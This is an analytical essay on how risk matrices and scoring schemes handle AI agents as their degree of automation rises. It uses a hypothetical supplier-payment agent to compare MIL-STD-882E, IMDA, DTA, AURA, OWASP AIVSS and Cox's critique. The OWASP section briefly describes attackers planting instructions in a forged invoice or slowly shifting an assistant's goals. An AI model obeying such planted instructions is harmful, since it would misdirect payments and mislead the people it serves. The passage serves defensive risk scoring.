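# Assessing the risk of AI systems when likelihood and severity change with the degree of automation

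## How risk matrices work and what automation changes

Risk assessment means estimating in advance what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers, hospitals, banks and armed forces use it mostly to decide which dangers to tackle first and who must sign off on the ones that remain. Their usual methods were developed for equipment whose behaviour changes little from year to year. Automation makes these methods harder to apply because, when a machine takes over more of a task from a person, accidents may become rarer or more common, and less or more severe. They may well become rarer and more severe at once. Safety engineers, statisticians and people who write rules for AI disagree about how assessors should handle these changes.

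Likelihood is how probable or frequent a harmful event is. It can be a number, usually called a probability, or a category such as "remote". Severity, sometimes called "impact" or "consequence", is how large the harm is if the event happens. Most safety engineers define risk as a combination of the two. That definition doesn't specify how to combine them, and much of the disagreement starts with that question.

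If both are numbers, the obvious combination is expected loss. Multiply the probability of each possible event by the size of its loss, then add up the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

A warehouse with a 1% chance each year of a $3 million fire and a 20% chance of a $50,000 flood has an expected loss of $40,000 a year, $30,000 from fire and $10,000 from flood. This is an average over many years, and no single year will cost $40,000. An owner whom the fire would bankrupt may reasonably care about more than the average.

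### The military matrix

Assessors often lack numerical estimates of likelihood and severity. They then use categories and a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level, such as Low or High, to each combination of a likelihood category and a severity category. A widely used example is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers military systems of every kind, from design to disposal. A 1984 edition already had a matrix of five rows and four columns.

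The standard distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to an accident, from a mishap, which is the accident. For each hazard, assessors place the mishap that could follow in one of four severity categories. Each category has criteria for injury, environmental damage and money, and meeting any one of them is enough. A mishap is Catastrophic if it causes a death or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause someone to miss at least one day of work, and losses from $100,000 up to $1 million. Anything smaller is Negligible. Each dollar limit is ten times the one below it, so two mishaps in the same category can differ almost tenfold in cost, and Catastrophic losses have no upper limit.

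Likelihood has five levels, from Frequent to Improbable, plus a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. The standard does not allow a hazard to be moved to Eliminated through training, warnings or protective equipment. The definitions in the rows below apply to a single item, such as one vehicle.

| Likelihood over the life of one item | Catastrophic (1): $10 million or more | Critical (2): $1 million to under $10 million | Marginal (3): $100,000 to under $1 million | Negligible (4): under $100,000 |
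|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): so unlikely that one can assume it will not occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

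Suppose a brake fault in a truck could put three soldiers in hospital, and engineers think it likely to happen at some point in the truck's life. The severity is Critical and the likelihood is Occasional, which gives the risk a code of 2C and a level of Serious. Before anyone drives the truck, an official with the right authority has to accept the risk, and for a Serious or High risk a representative of the users must formally concur. If the engineers add a backup circuit that makes the accident unlikely, the code becomes 2D and the level drops to Medium. The severity stays Critical because a brake failure that still causes an accident would be as harmful as before.

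A second set of likelihood definitions applies to a whole fleet. If an event is Remote for one truck, the army can reasonably expect to see it in the fleet. The practical meaning of a likelihood level therefore depends on the number of trucks, and the number of decisions a machine makes has a similar effect.

Under the standard, representative data on frequency are generally preferable to verbal judgement, and Improbable means a probability of less than about one in a million. Without such data, assessors use the verbal descriptions. The levels are conventions. For example, an Air Force supplement for one of its test centres relabels the standard's Serious as Medium. The new label doesn't change the danger, but it may change the rank of the person who must approve the risk.

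The matrix has been stable. The amended text of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The changes Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* concern civilian harm and minor wording, not the matrix. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a successor edition still depended on a recommendation and an approval.

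It would be unfair to describe these ratings as permanent. Assessors rate a hazard "at a given point in time", and the first assessment serves as a baseline. After a system enters service, the Department of Defense expects programme offices to watch for changes in its users, software, hardware and missions, and to seek fresh acceptance if a risk turns out higher than they thought. The trouble comes from a fixed score, meaning a rating that somebody gives a system or hazard once and does not recalculate when its degree of automation changes. A matrix makes fixed scores easy to produce, because a cell has no entry for how much the machine was doing when the assessor filled it in. (For software the standard does look at this, through categories of control authority that stand in for likelihood.)

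### Degrees of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a task a machine does without a person, from gathering information to carrying out the action. The classic scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), in which Sheridan and Verplank studied how an operator and a computer could split the work of running remotely operated underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms.

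In its commonly cited form, their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 the computer can act, but only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports on request, and at level 9 it reports only if its program calls for it. At level 10 the person has no part in the task.

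A machine can do nearly all of one part of a job and nearly none of another, which a single number for the degree of automation doesn't capture. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In paying a supplier, the stages would be reading the invoice, checking it against the order, deciding to pay and sending the money. If software reads and checks every invoice but cannot send money, the task is highly automated at the first two stages and hardly automated at the last.

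Degree of automation is easy to confuse with action-space, the range of actions a system has the tools and permissions to take. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, makes a related distinction between the action-space and the autonomy of AI agents. Agents here are programs built on language models that plan and act over several steps towards a goal. In the framework, an agent's action-space depends on its tools and permissions, such as whether it can reach outside services or only a sealed test environment, and whether it can change a database or only read it. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The framework describes four degrees of involvement: a person may review every action, approve significant steps such as any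 payment, approve only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or simply observe and perhaps audit later.

Autonomy and action-space vary separately. An agent that pays bills of up to $50 without supervision has high autonomy but a small action-space. One that can move any sum in the company's accounts, but only with a manager's approval, has low autonomy and a large action-space. Automation is also not quite the same as autonomy. A script that pays the rent on the first of each month automates the task about as fully as possible without making any decisions.

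### What changes when a machine does more

Automation can change how often the system fails, how often someone or something catches the failure, how much harm each failure does, and how many decisions are open to failure.

Automation may raise or lower the failure rate. Software does not get tired and mistype an account number, but an agent can misread what its user wanted and make a plan that contradicts it, which IMDA lists among the risks of agents.

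Catching failures is harder to reason about because, as Parasuraman and colleagues stress, automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A clerk who used to enter payments and now approves them has a different job, and may be worse at it. IMDA regards automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, as a growing concern as agents become more capable. It recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. Risk depends on the propagation probability, the chance that a failure, once it occurs, causes harm because nothing stops it.

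Severity depends partly on action-space, since an agent cannot lose money it has no permission to move. It also depends on how long a fault runs before someone notices it, so weaker supervision can raise severity as well as likelihood. According to the lumberjack effect, a hypothesis in human-factors research, more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

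The number of decisions tends to grow when each one costs less. Ten times as many decisions, at the same failure rate and propagation probability, lead to ten times as many harmful failures. The propagation probability may well rise too, because people cannot check everything. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale.

A risk matrix has only two axes for these four quantities. Severity has its own axis, and the other three are combined into likelihood, where changes in them can cancel out. If automation halves the failure rate and reviewers then miss twice as large a share of the failures, the likelihood of harm stays the same, and the matrix would not show an assessor that safety now depends much more on the machine and much less on the reviewers.

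### An agent that handles payments

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to handle payments to its suppliers. An ordinary wrong payment costs $2,000. A repeating fault can also send payment after payment to the wrong account until someone stops it.

| Setting | Wrong payments a year | Loss from them | Repeating fault, once in ten years | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
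| Agent drafts, clerk pays | 200 | $400,000 | None | $400,000 |
| Agent pays after approval | 80 | $160,000 | $500,000 each time, or $50,000 a year | $210,000 |
| Agent pays alone | 20 | $40,000 | $5 million each time, or $500,000 a year | $540,000 |

On the ten-level scale, the drafting agent is at about level 4, the agent that waits for approval is at level 5, and the agent that pays alone is at level 7 or above. The first step up also enlarges the action-space, because the agent gains permission to send money. The second step doesn't change that permission, but a person no longer has to approve the payment.

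The number of ordinary mistakes falls with each step in automation, from 200 to 80 to 20, but expected loss falls and then rises to more than it was at the start. The repeating fault is no more frequent when the agent pays alone than when it waits for approval, but it costs ten times as much because it runs for longer before anyone stops it. It accounts for $500,000 of the $540,000 expected loss when the agent pays alone. In a year without the fault, that arrangement is by far the cheapest of the three. If the fault has an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring each year, the company has a 59% chance of avoiding it for the first five years, in which case its accounts would make full automation look like an excellent decision.

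The military matrix's dollar limits can easily be applied to invoices, although it was not designed for them. Assume the agent stays in service for ten years. A $2,000 error is Negligible in severity and Frequent in all three settings, so the risk level is Medium each time, and the drop from 200 errors to 20 does not change it. The repeating fault is likely to occur sometime in ten years, which makes it Occasional. If it costs $500,000, its severity is Marginal and the risk level is again Medium. If it costs $5 million, its severity is Critical and the risk level is Serious. The result also depends heavily on what counts as one event. An assessor who treated the drafting agent's errors over a year as a single loss of $400,000 would have to rate that loss Serious too.

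If a company rated each error separately and never updated the rating it gave the agent when it was only drafting, its records would show Medium for an arrangement that is Serious on the same matrix. Reassessing the agent at each step would fix that, but drafting and paying after approval would still have the same rating, even though one costs nearly twice as much as the other.

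## The case for keeping risk scores and adding automation to them

The company in the payment example rated its agent when it could only draft payments, and never rated it again. A defender of risk scores can fairly blame the company's habits and say it should rate the agent again. The company's list of risks would then have three entries, "agent drafts", "agent pays after approval" and "agent pays alone", each with its own likelihood and severity. The third would be rated Serious, and somebody senior would have to decide whether to accept it.

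An organisation with 300 uses of AI can't commission an engineering study of each one, but it can fill in a risk matrix for each and redo it when an agent gets new powers. Many staff will know the format from fire safety or fraud. Every kind of risk gets one of the same few ratings, so a board can compare uncontrolled payments by an AI agent with a leaking roof and decide which to fix first.

A defender of risk scores can concede that a matrix is coarse, since it is meant to pick out the cases that deserve a closer look, and someone can then calculate the risk in those cases. If so, it hardly matters that a system that drafts and one that pays after approval get the same rating, as long as one that pays on its own gets a higher rating. A scoring method that includes automation should at least change its rating when automation changes the risk a great deal, and preferably for the right reason.

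### Matrices for AI companies and governments

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made much of this case to leading AI developers that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They reviewed ten risk assessment techniques that industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power already use. They "strongly recommended" three of them, including risk matrices. They only encouraged the use of STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions, because it takes so long to learn and apply.

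Their reasons were mostly practical. Matrices are easy to use and show to auditors, and they let a company list catastrophic risks from AI alongside financial and legal ones. Koessler and Schuett suggested adding a "global" category of harm above "catastrophic" and giving severity more weight than likelihood. A global harm of medium likelihood could then have top priority, while a major harm would rank lower even at the highest likelihood.

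Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that risk matrices have limits. If assessors split one risk into ten narrower ones, each looks less likely and less harmful, so the same danger can get a lower rating. Two risks in the lowest category don't add up to one in the next. Assessors also have to decide how many deaths belong in the same category as how many dollars, which no calculation can settle. The risk analyst Tony Cox had already published proofs of more serious errors. Where likelihood is too uncertain to rate, Koessler and Schuett proposed rating vulnerability instead, which depends mainly on how good the existing controls are. They also warned that all ten techniques together would not be enough for catastrophic risks.

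This advice is three years old and focuses more on the dangers of new models than on how much of a job to hand over to an agent. It gives reasons a company might want a matrix but doesn't cover where automation should go in it.

The AI impact assessment tool from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) currently uses a risk matrix. Under the tool's instructions, *Inherent risk assessment*, staff rate the likelihood and consequence of eight kinds of risk, look up each pair in the matrix and explain the result. If they are unsure or disagree, they choose the higher rating. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. DTA (2025) intends to update its guidance as policy and technology change.

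An earlier version used a matrix with five levels of likelihood: Rare, Unlikely, Possible, Likely and Almost certain. According to DTA's *About the AI impact assessment tool*, 21 agencies tried out this version in late 2024. The table below shows the rating for each combination of likelihood and consequence. The ratings come from DTA's *Threshold assessment* and are the same in DTA's *Risk assessment for use of AI*.

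| Consequence | Rated Low if | Rated Medium if | Rated High if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Possible or less likely | Likely or Almost certain | Never |
| Minor | Unlikely or Rare | Possible or more likely | Never |
| Moderate | Rare | Anything in between | Almost certain |
| Major | Never | Unlikely or Rare | Possible or more likely |
| Severe | Never | Rare | Unlikely or more likely |

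In the pilot, a single Medium risk required a full assessment unless the agency changed its plans until every risk was Low. Nineteen of the 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence are rated Medium or High, and a risk with a Severe consequence is never rated Low, however unlikely it is. This is a cautious way to sort cases, and it suits the defender's argument because a Medium rating leads to closer examination.

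The pilot's risk assessment works less well for spotting a change in automation. None of its nine questions asked how much the AI does without a person. Staff had to take that into account themselves, under a general instruction that the rating should reflect the scope, function and controls of the use. Even if they do, the rating may not change. Suppose an AI assistant drafts decisions on benefit claims and an officer sends them. Wrongful refusals are Possible and their consequence is Moderate, so the rating is Medium. The agency then lets the assistant send the decisions itself. Wrongful refusals become Unlikely, but nobody catches them for months, so their consequence is Major. The rating is still Medium, even though the agency reassessed the system, as it should, and the risk is now quite different.

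### Singapore's factors

An assessor re-rating an agent needs to know which features affect each rating. Singapore's IMDA framework for AI agents, the source of the distinction between autonomy and action-space, lists such features in version 1.5 (May 2026). It marks each one as affecting likelihood, impact or both.

| Factor | Counts towards | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Errors are costly, or important business processes depend on the agent |
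| Sensitive data | Impact | The agent can see personal or confidential data, especially if it remembers them between sessions |
| Scope of action | Impact | The agent can change data as well as read them, or has a wide range of tools |
| Reversibility | Impact | Its actions are hard to undo |
| External systems | Both | The agent can leak data or disrupt other people's systems (impact), and outsiders can attack it through them (likelihood) |
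| Autonomy | Likelihood | The agent chooses its own steps instead of following a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | The task has more steps, or each needs more analysis |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | The organisation can't fully see or control how the agent works |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents interact, or their outputs feed back into each other |

The last two rows are new in this version, which followed feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA sets no scale or weights and gives no rule for combining the factors, so two careful assessors could rate the same agent differently. The list does make a simple distinction between action-space, which mostly determines how bad a failure could be, and autonomy, which determines how likely one is. For example, an agent that emails customers can't unsend a mistaken email, whereas one that schedules meetings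 can reschedule them. Being unable to undo a mistake counts towards impact, however closely the agent follows its instructions.

The division is too simple for autonomy, which affects severity as well as likelihood. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA warns that agents act so fast that overseers may fail to stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. It also describes how one mistake can grow through later steps, as when an agent invents an inventory figure and other parts of the system then order far too much. Both problems make failures larger, and both get worse when no person checks the work between steps. IMDA counts access to external systems on both axes and could have done the same with autonomy.

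In the payment example, the repeating fault becomes ten times as costly but no more frequent when the company stops requiring approval. An assessor who follows the list would raise likelihood and leave impact unchanged. On the military matrix, the fault would move from Occasional to Probable while staying Marginal, which makes it Serious. This happens to be the correct level, but for the wrong reason, and people choose remedies based on the reason. A manager who hears that the fault has become more frequent will pay for more testing, while one who hears that each occurrence now costs ten times as much will put a daily limit on payments, which would help much more.

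IMDA's list can also be wrong about the direction of autonomy's effect. In the list, greater autonomy can only raise the likelihood of error, but in the example ordinary mistakes become rarer when the agent pays alone. IMDA's general definition of autonomy includes how closely people are involved, while the description in the list covers only how freely the agent plans its steps. A payment agent with a strict procedure would count as low in autonomy by that description whether or not anyone approved its payments. Assessors would do better to use the general definition and ask how each change in autonomy affects both the likelihood and severity ratings.

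### Choosing the degree of automation from the score

IMDA's framework also describes a company that used scores the other way round, to set the degree of automation. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation to businesses, replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before the launch, it scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores placed each type in a tier, which determined how much the agent was allowed to do.

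| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | The agent diagnoses and proposes; an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | People only |

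In most methods that add automation to a score, the assessor rates a system whose degree of automation is already decided. Dayos rated the task first and then chose the degree of automation. This avoids the outdated rating in the payment example, because an agent can't move up to a riskier type of request unless somebody changes its tier. The company plans to revisit tier 3 as safeguards improve.

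None of the three questions is about likelihood. Omitting it is sensible up to a point, because nobody had a record of how often a new agent would go wrong, whereas an engineer can say immediately whether a password reset is reversible. But small errors add up. If a bad reset wastes ten minutes, a thousand of them waste about a month of one person's working time, and the answers to the three questions would not show that.

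Much also depends on which tier each task is put in. Access requests are in tier 1 because they are classed as fully reversible, while changes to permissions are in tier 3. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent should never have granted, but can't undo what the person read in the meantime. The third question is harder to interpret than the others. If people can't review every step of a task, that could be a reason to automate it or to keep the agent away from it, and IMDA doesn't explain which way Dayos counted it. IMDA reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates for any tier, so the case is evidence that a company can run such a scheme cheaply, but not yet that the tasks are in the right tiers.

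### AURA: averaging the factors

Other methods turn automation into a number and put it into a formula. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) does this for individual actions by an agent, such as submitting a form. A language model identifies the relevant features of the situation ("contexts") and the kinds of risk involved ("dimensions"). Autonomy can be one of the dimensions, alongside others such as privacy or consent. The model then scores each pair of a dimension and a context from 0 to 1, and a person can correct the score. AURA does not rate likelihood and severity separately.

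The overall score, gamma, is a weighted average of weighted averages:

γ = Σᵢ uᵢ (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ)

normalised γ = 100 × γ ÷ Σᵢ uᵢ

Here sᵢⱼ is the score for dimension i in context j, pᵢⱼ is the weight of that context within the dimension (these weights add up to 1), and uᵢ is the weight of the dimension. Under Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample thresholds, the agent goes ahead below 30, takes some precaution from 30 to 60, and refers the action to a person above 60.

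Suppose the payment agent is about to pay a long-time supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. The payment might be scored as follows, using invented numbers and equal weights, which are one of the options in AURA.

| Dimension | Long-standing supplier | Bank details changed yesterday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Consent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Reversibility | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

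Gamma is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.85. Dividing by the three dimensions and multiplying by 100 gives 28, so the agent sends the money. Changed bank details are a classic sign of invoice fraud, which is why reversibility has the worst possible score, but the five harmless scores offset it.

Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipated this problem and added a second measure, the variance of the scores around their average. In the example it is 0.11, or 66 on an optional scale that runs to 100. They recommend a targeted review of the outliers when gamma is low and variance is high, which is right for this payment. However, they don't define high variance, and their sample thresholds use gamma alone. Users can also write rules that override the average, for instance to refer any action with a high score on one dimension. Such a rule is a good idea, but it protects the company without using gamma.

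The DTA's rule of taking the highest rating has the opposite weakness. It would catch the changed bank details, but it would rate an action with one bad score the same as an action with eight. That seems the safer mistake when deciding whether to let an agent act alone, because a person can sort out a few needless referrals but not a payment that nobody referred.

The weights in AURA rest on judgement. Satta Chiris and Mishra compared 11 governance frameworks and standards, and found accountability in all of them and fairness in ten. As an example, they propose giving 50% of the total weight to such universal dimensions, 40% to dimensions specific to the field and 10% to dimensions specific to the action. Agreement among people who write rules can't establish which features of an agent lead to losses, and 10% looks low for action-specific risks when the action is an irreversible payment.

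In the worked case, an agent that signs up for websites has a gamma of 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1, just under the 0.60 at which the software would block the action. Consent scored 0.80 and autonomy 0.72. The case omits the weights and two of the five scores, so readers can't check how the average came to 0.58.

### OWASP: adding the factors

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a more detailed scheme with a narrower purpose, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. It rates security flaws in AI agents, such as a weakness that lets an attacker plant false instructions. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) presented version 0.8 in March 2026.

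The starting point is a flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10 for how severe a software flaw is. Assessors then rate the agent on ten factors: autonomy, tools, control through ordinary language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents and ability to modify itself. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. For autonomy, 0 means that a person is always in the loop, 0.5 that the agent acts alone only where little is at stake, and 1 that it acts alone in live or critical systems. The formula is:

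score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 without good safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. The result is Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker slowly shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, which gives 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1 and raises the rating from Low to High. OWASP concludes from such cases that restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory will do more good than patching the flaw, because most of the score comes from how the organisation has set up the agent. A plain CVSS score could not have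 shown this, which is probably the best argument for including automation in a score.

The same example shows the problem with adding up factor scores. The assistant scores 0 for tools, because it has none, and 0.5 for autonomy. It reaches High because it scores 1 on six other factors, including opacity and control through ordinary language. Every factor has the same weight, a tenth of the total. An agent with full autonomy and the widest access to tools, but 0 on every other factor, has a sum of 2. A much more limited agent that scores 0.5 on five factors has a sum of 2.5, so it gets the higher score for the same flaw.

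The formula gives the smallest increase to the worst flaws because the scale stops at 10, although OWASP describes the factors as "force multipliers". Going from no autonomy to full autonomy adds 0.77 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 and 0.06 to one with 9.4. The ten worked examples have CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4 and final scores between 7.1 and 10, and seven end up rated Critical. A security team that already had too many urgent flaws would not learn much from these scores about which to fix first.

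T has some basis in evidence because it depends on what attackers have done, although OWASP chose its values by argument. The lowest value for M, 0.67, comes from what OWASP calls "framework design consensus", and it plans to calibrate the figure when organisations report how well their safeguards work. It gives no incident data for weighting the ten factors equally. OWASP calls its December 2025 survey an external validation signal, but the respondents were contributors to the project. They ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, whereas it has the lowest score of the ten risks in the worked examples. Each example covers only one scenario, so the survey doesn't contradict the scores, but it does little to confirm them.

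OWASP rightly tells users to treat scores within one band as equivalent and never to average scores across flaws, because the steps on the scale are not equal in size. The same objection applies to the formula's central sum, which counts half a point of memory the same as half a point of autonomy.

### Scoring the payment agent

The scheme can be applied to the payment example if an attacker causes the repeating fault by hiding instructions in a forged invoice. The example assumes a CVSS score of 6.0 in all three settings, a known method of attack (T = 0.97), no other safeguards (M = 1) and a total of 3.0 for the eight factors other than autonomy and tools. The drafting agent gets 0 for tools because it can only read. Once it can send money, it gets 0.5 because it has limited permission to make changes.

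| Setting | Autonomy | Tools | Sum of factors | Score | Expected yearly loss from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts, clerk pays | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.2 (High) | None |
| Agent pays after approval | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 (High) | $50,000 |
| Agent pays alone | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 (High) | $500,000 |

The scores put the three settings in the right order but don't show how much they differ. A tenfold rise in expected loss adds only 0.3 to the score, and by OWASP's own advice the company should treat all three settings as equivalent. With a CVSS score of 5.0, the results would be 6.5, 6.7 and 7.2, and letting the system pay on its own would raise the rating from Medium to High. So whether the method picks out the dangerous step depends on how close the flaw's score already was to a boundary between ratings.

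The score depends even more on how the assessor counts the approval. Autonomy scores 0 because a manager checks every payment, but an assessor could also count the manager as a partial safeguard and set M to 0.83. The score for paying after approval then drops from 7.4 to 6.1, which is Medium, and the three settings no longer look alike. This choice changes the score more than three times as much as removing the manager does.

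## The case against fixed likelihood and severity scores

A company that re-rates its payment agent whenever it changes the agent's powers avoids relying on old ratings, but it can still rank its risks in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that it can be false to assume, as defenders of risk matrices do, that higher ratings, though coarse, usually go with larger risks. It also showed that matrices do worst when common events are mild and severe events are rare. Automation produces this pattern if it makes failures rarer but worse.

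Cox judges a risk matrix by whether its ratings agree with frequency multiplied by severity. By that standard, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is range compression, where risks that differ greatly in size get the same rating. A smaller risk can also get a higher rating than a larger one, and two people can give the same risks opposite ratings because they interpret the categories differently. An organisation also cannot divide its safety budget by rating, because a cheap fix for a Medium risk may prevent more harm than an expensive fix for a High one.

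### How much fits into one cell

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example in which a likelihood band runs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year and a severity band runs from one to ten deaths. Two hazards in the cell where those bands meet can differ by a factor of 100 in expected deaths.

Some cells in the US military matrix are much wider. In an optional appendix, the Department of Defense gives example probabilities for each likelihood level. Frequent means 10% or more, Probable 1% to 10%, Occasional 0.1% to 1%, Remote from one in a million to 0.1%, and Improbable anything lower. Any risk that is Remote and Critical gets the code 2D and the level Medium. That could be a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $1, or a chance of just under 0.1% of losing almost $10 million, an expected loss of nearly $10,000.

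With these probabilities, the matrix separates Low risks from High ones. The largest Low risk has an expected loss of just under $1,000, and the smallest High risk has one of $10,000. But a Medium risk can have a larger expected loss than a High one. A 90% chance of losing $90,000 is Frequent and Negligible, which makes it Medium, and its expected loss is $81,000. A 1.5% chance of losing $1 million is Probable and Critical, which makes it High, but its expected loss is only $15,000. An official who used these levels to set priorities would deal with the smaller expected loss first.

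The top severity category, Catastrophic, has no upper limit. Suppose a fault in a trading program would cost $12 million, and the firm then lets the program trade so much faster that the same fault would cost $440 million, roughly what a software failure cost the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Both losses count as Catastrophic, so if the likelihood stays the same, the rating does too, even though the expected loss rises 37-fold. Reassessing the program after the change wouldn't raise the severity score, because there is no higher category.

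Matrices for AI have the same gap. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, includes a matrix that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A likelihood of 1 could mean a chance below 1%, and a severity of 5 could mean a death or a loss of more than $10 million. A 0.9% chance of losing $400 million would then score 5 (1 × 5), the same as a 95% chance of mildly inconveniencing a user (5 × 1).

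### When severe failures are rare

Cox's simplest case has two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as high. A hazard that is high on both scales is High, one that is low on both is Low, and the rest are Medium. Cox then supposes that the more severe a hazard is, the rarer it is:

frequency = z − severity

With z = 0.75, the hazards come out like this:

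| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every hazard rated Low has a product of likelihood and severity above 0.125, and every hazard rated Medium has a product of 0.125 or less. Anyone who uses the ratings to decide whether a Medium or a Low hazard is larger will therefore always be wrong. A coin toss would be right half the time, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

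The rows could be degrees of automation, from a person doing most of the work and making frequent small mistakes to a machine doing most of it and making rare large ones. An organisation that wanted the lowest rating would choose the middle row, which has more than twice the expected loss of the first or last.

The order is completely reversed for any z above 0.5 and below 1, not just for 0.75. If z is greater than 1, the hazards in the middle are rated High and the order is correct. A negative correlation between frequency and severity therefore isn't enough to reverse the order, because the result also depends on where the category limits fall. An assessor who doesn't know the numbers can't tell which case applies.

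Talbot, a risk consultant, objects that people rarely use two-by-two matrices. That is fair, and a larger matrix makes the errors less extreme, but it doesn't remove them. The matrix that misranked the $81,000 and $15,000 risks had twenty cells, and again the rarer, more severe risk wrongly got the higher rating.

Frequency and severity are also often negatively correlated. In a passage reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), Cox warns that this "may be common in practice", for instance when a list of risks mixes rare disasters with everyday mishaps. He accepts that matrices can be very useful when frequency and severity rise together, but rejects the defence that a matrix, though imprecise, at least directs attention to the most serious problems. Safety work makes negative correlation more likely, because organisations try hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which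 makes them rarer. Whether automation usually makes failures rarer and worse is an empirical question, but a method for rating automated systems should still work if it does.

### What a consistent matrix would look like

Cox also asked what a matrix would need to agree with a quantitative ranking. Full agreement is impossible. On a graph of probability against severity, all the points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a rarer event must be more severe to have the same expected loss. The borders between the matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow such a curve.

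Cox therefore settled for three weaker conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains. Weak consistency requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Betweenness means a small increase in probability and severity can't move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. Consistent colouring requires cells that contain risks of the same size to have the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

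Weak consistency alone rules out any matrix in which a Low cell and a High cell share an edge. A curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would pass through both cells. Points just above the curve in the Low cell would then be larger risks than points just below it in the High cell, which violates the condition. A matrix with both Low and High cells therefore needs at least three categories.

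When all three conditions hold, a three-by-three matrix with three ratings can have only one pattern. With equal steps on both axes, it is this:

| Probability | Severity below 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | Low | Medium | High |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Below 1/3 | Low | Low | Low |

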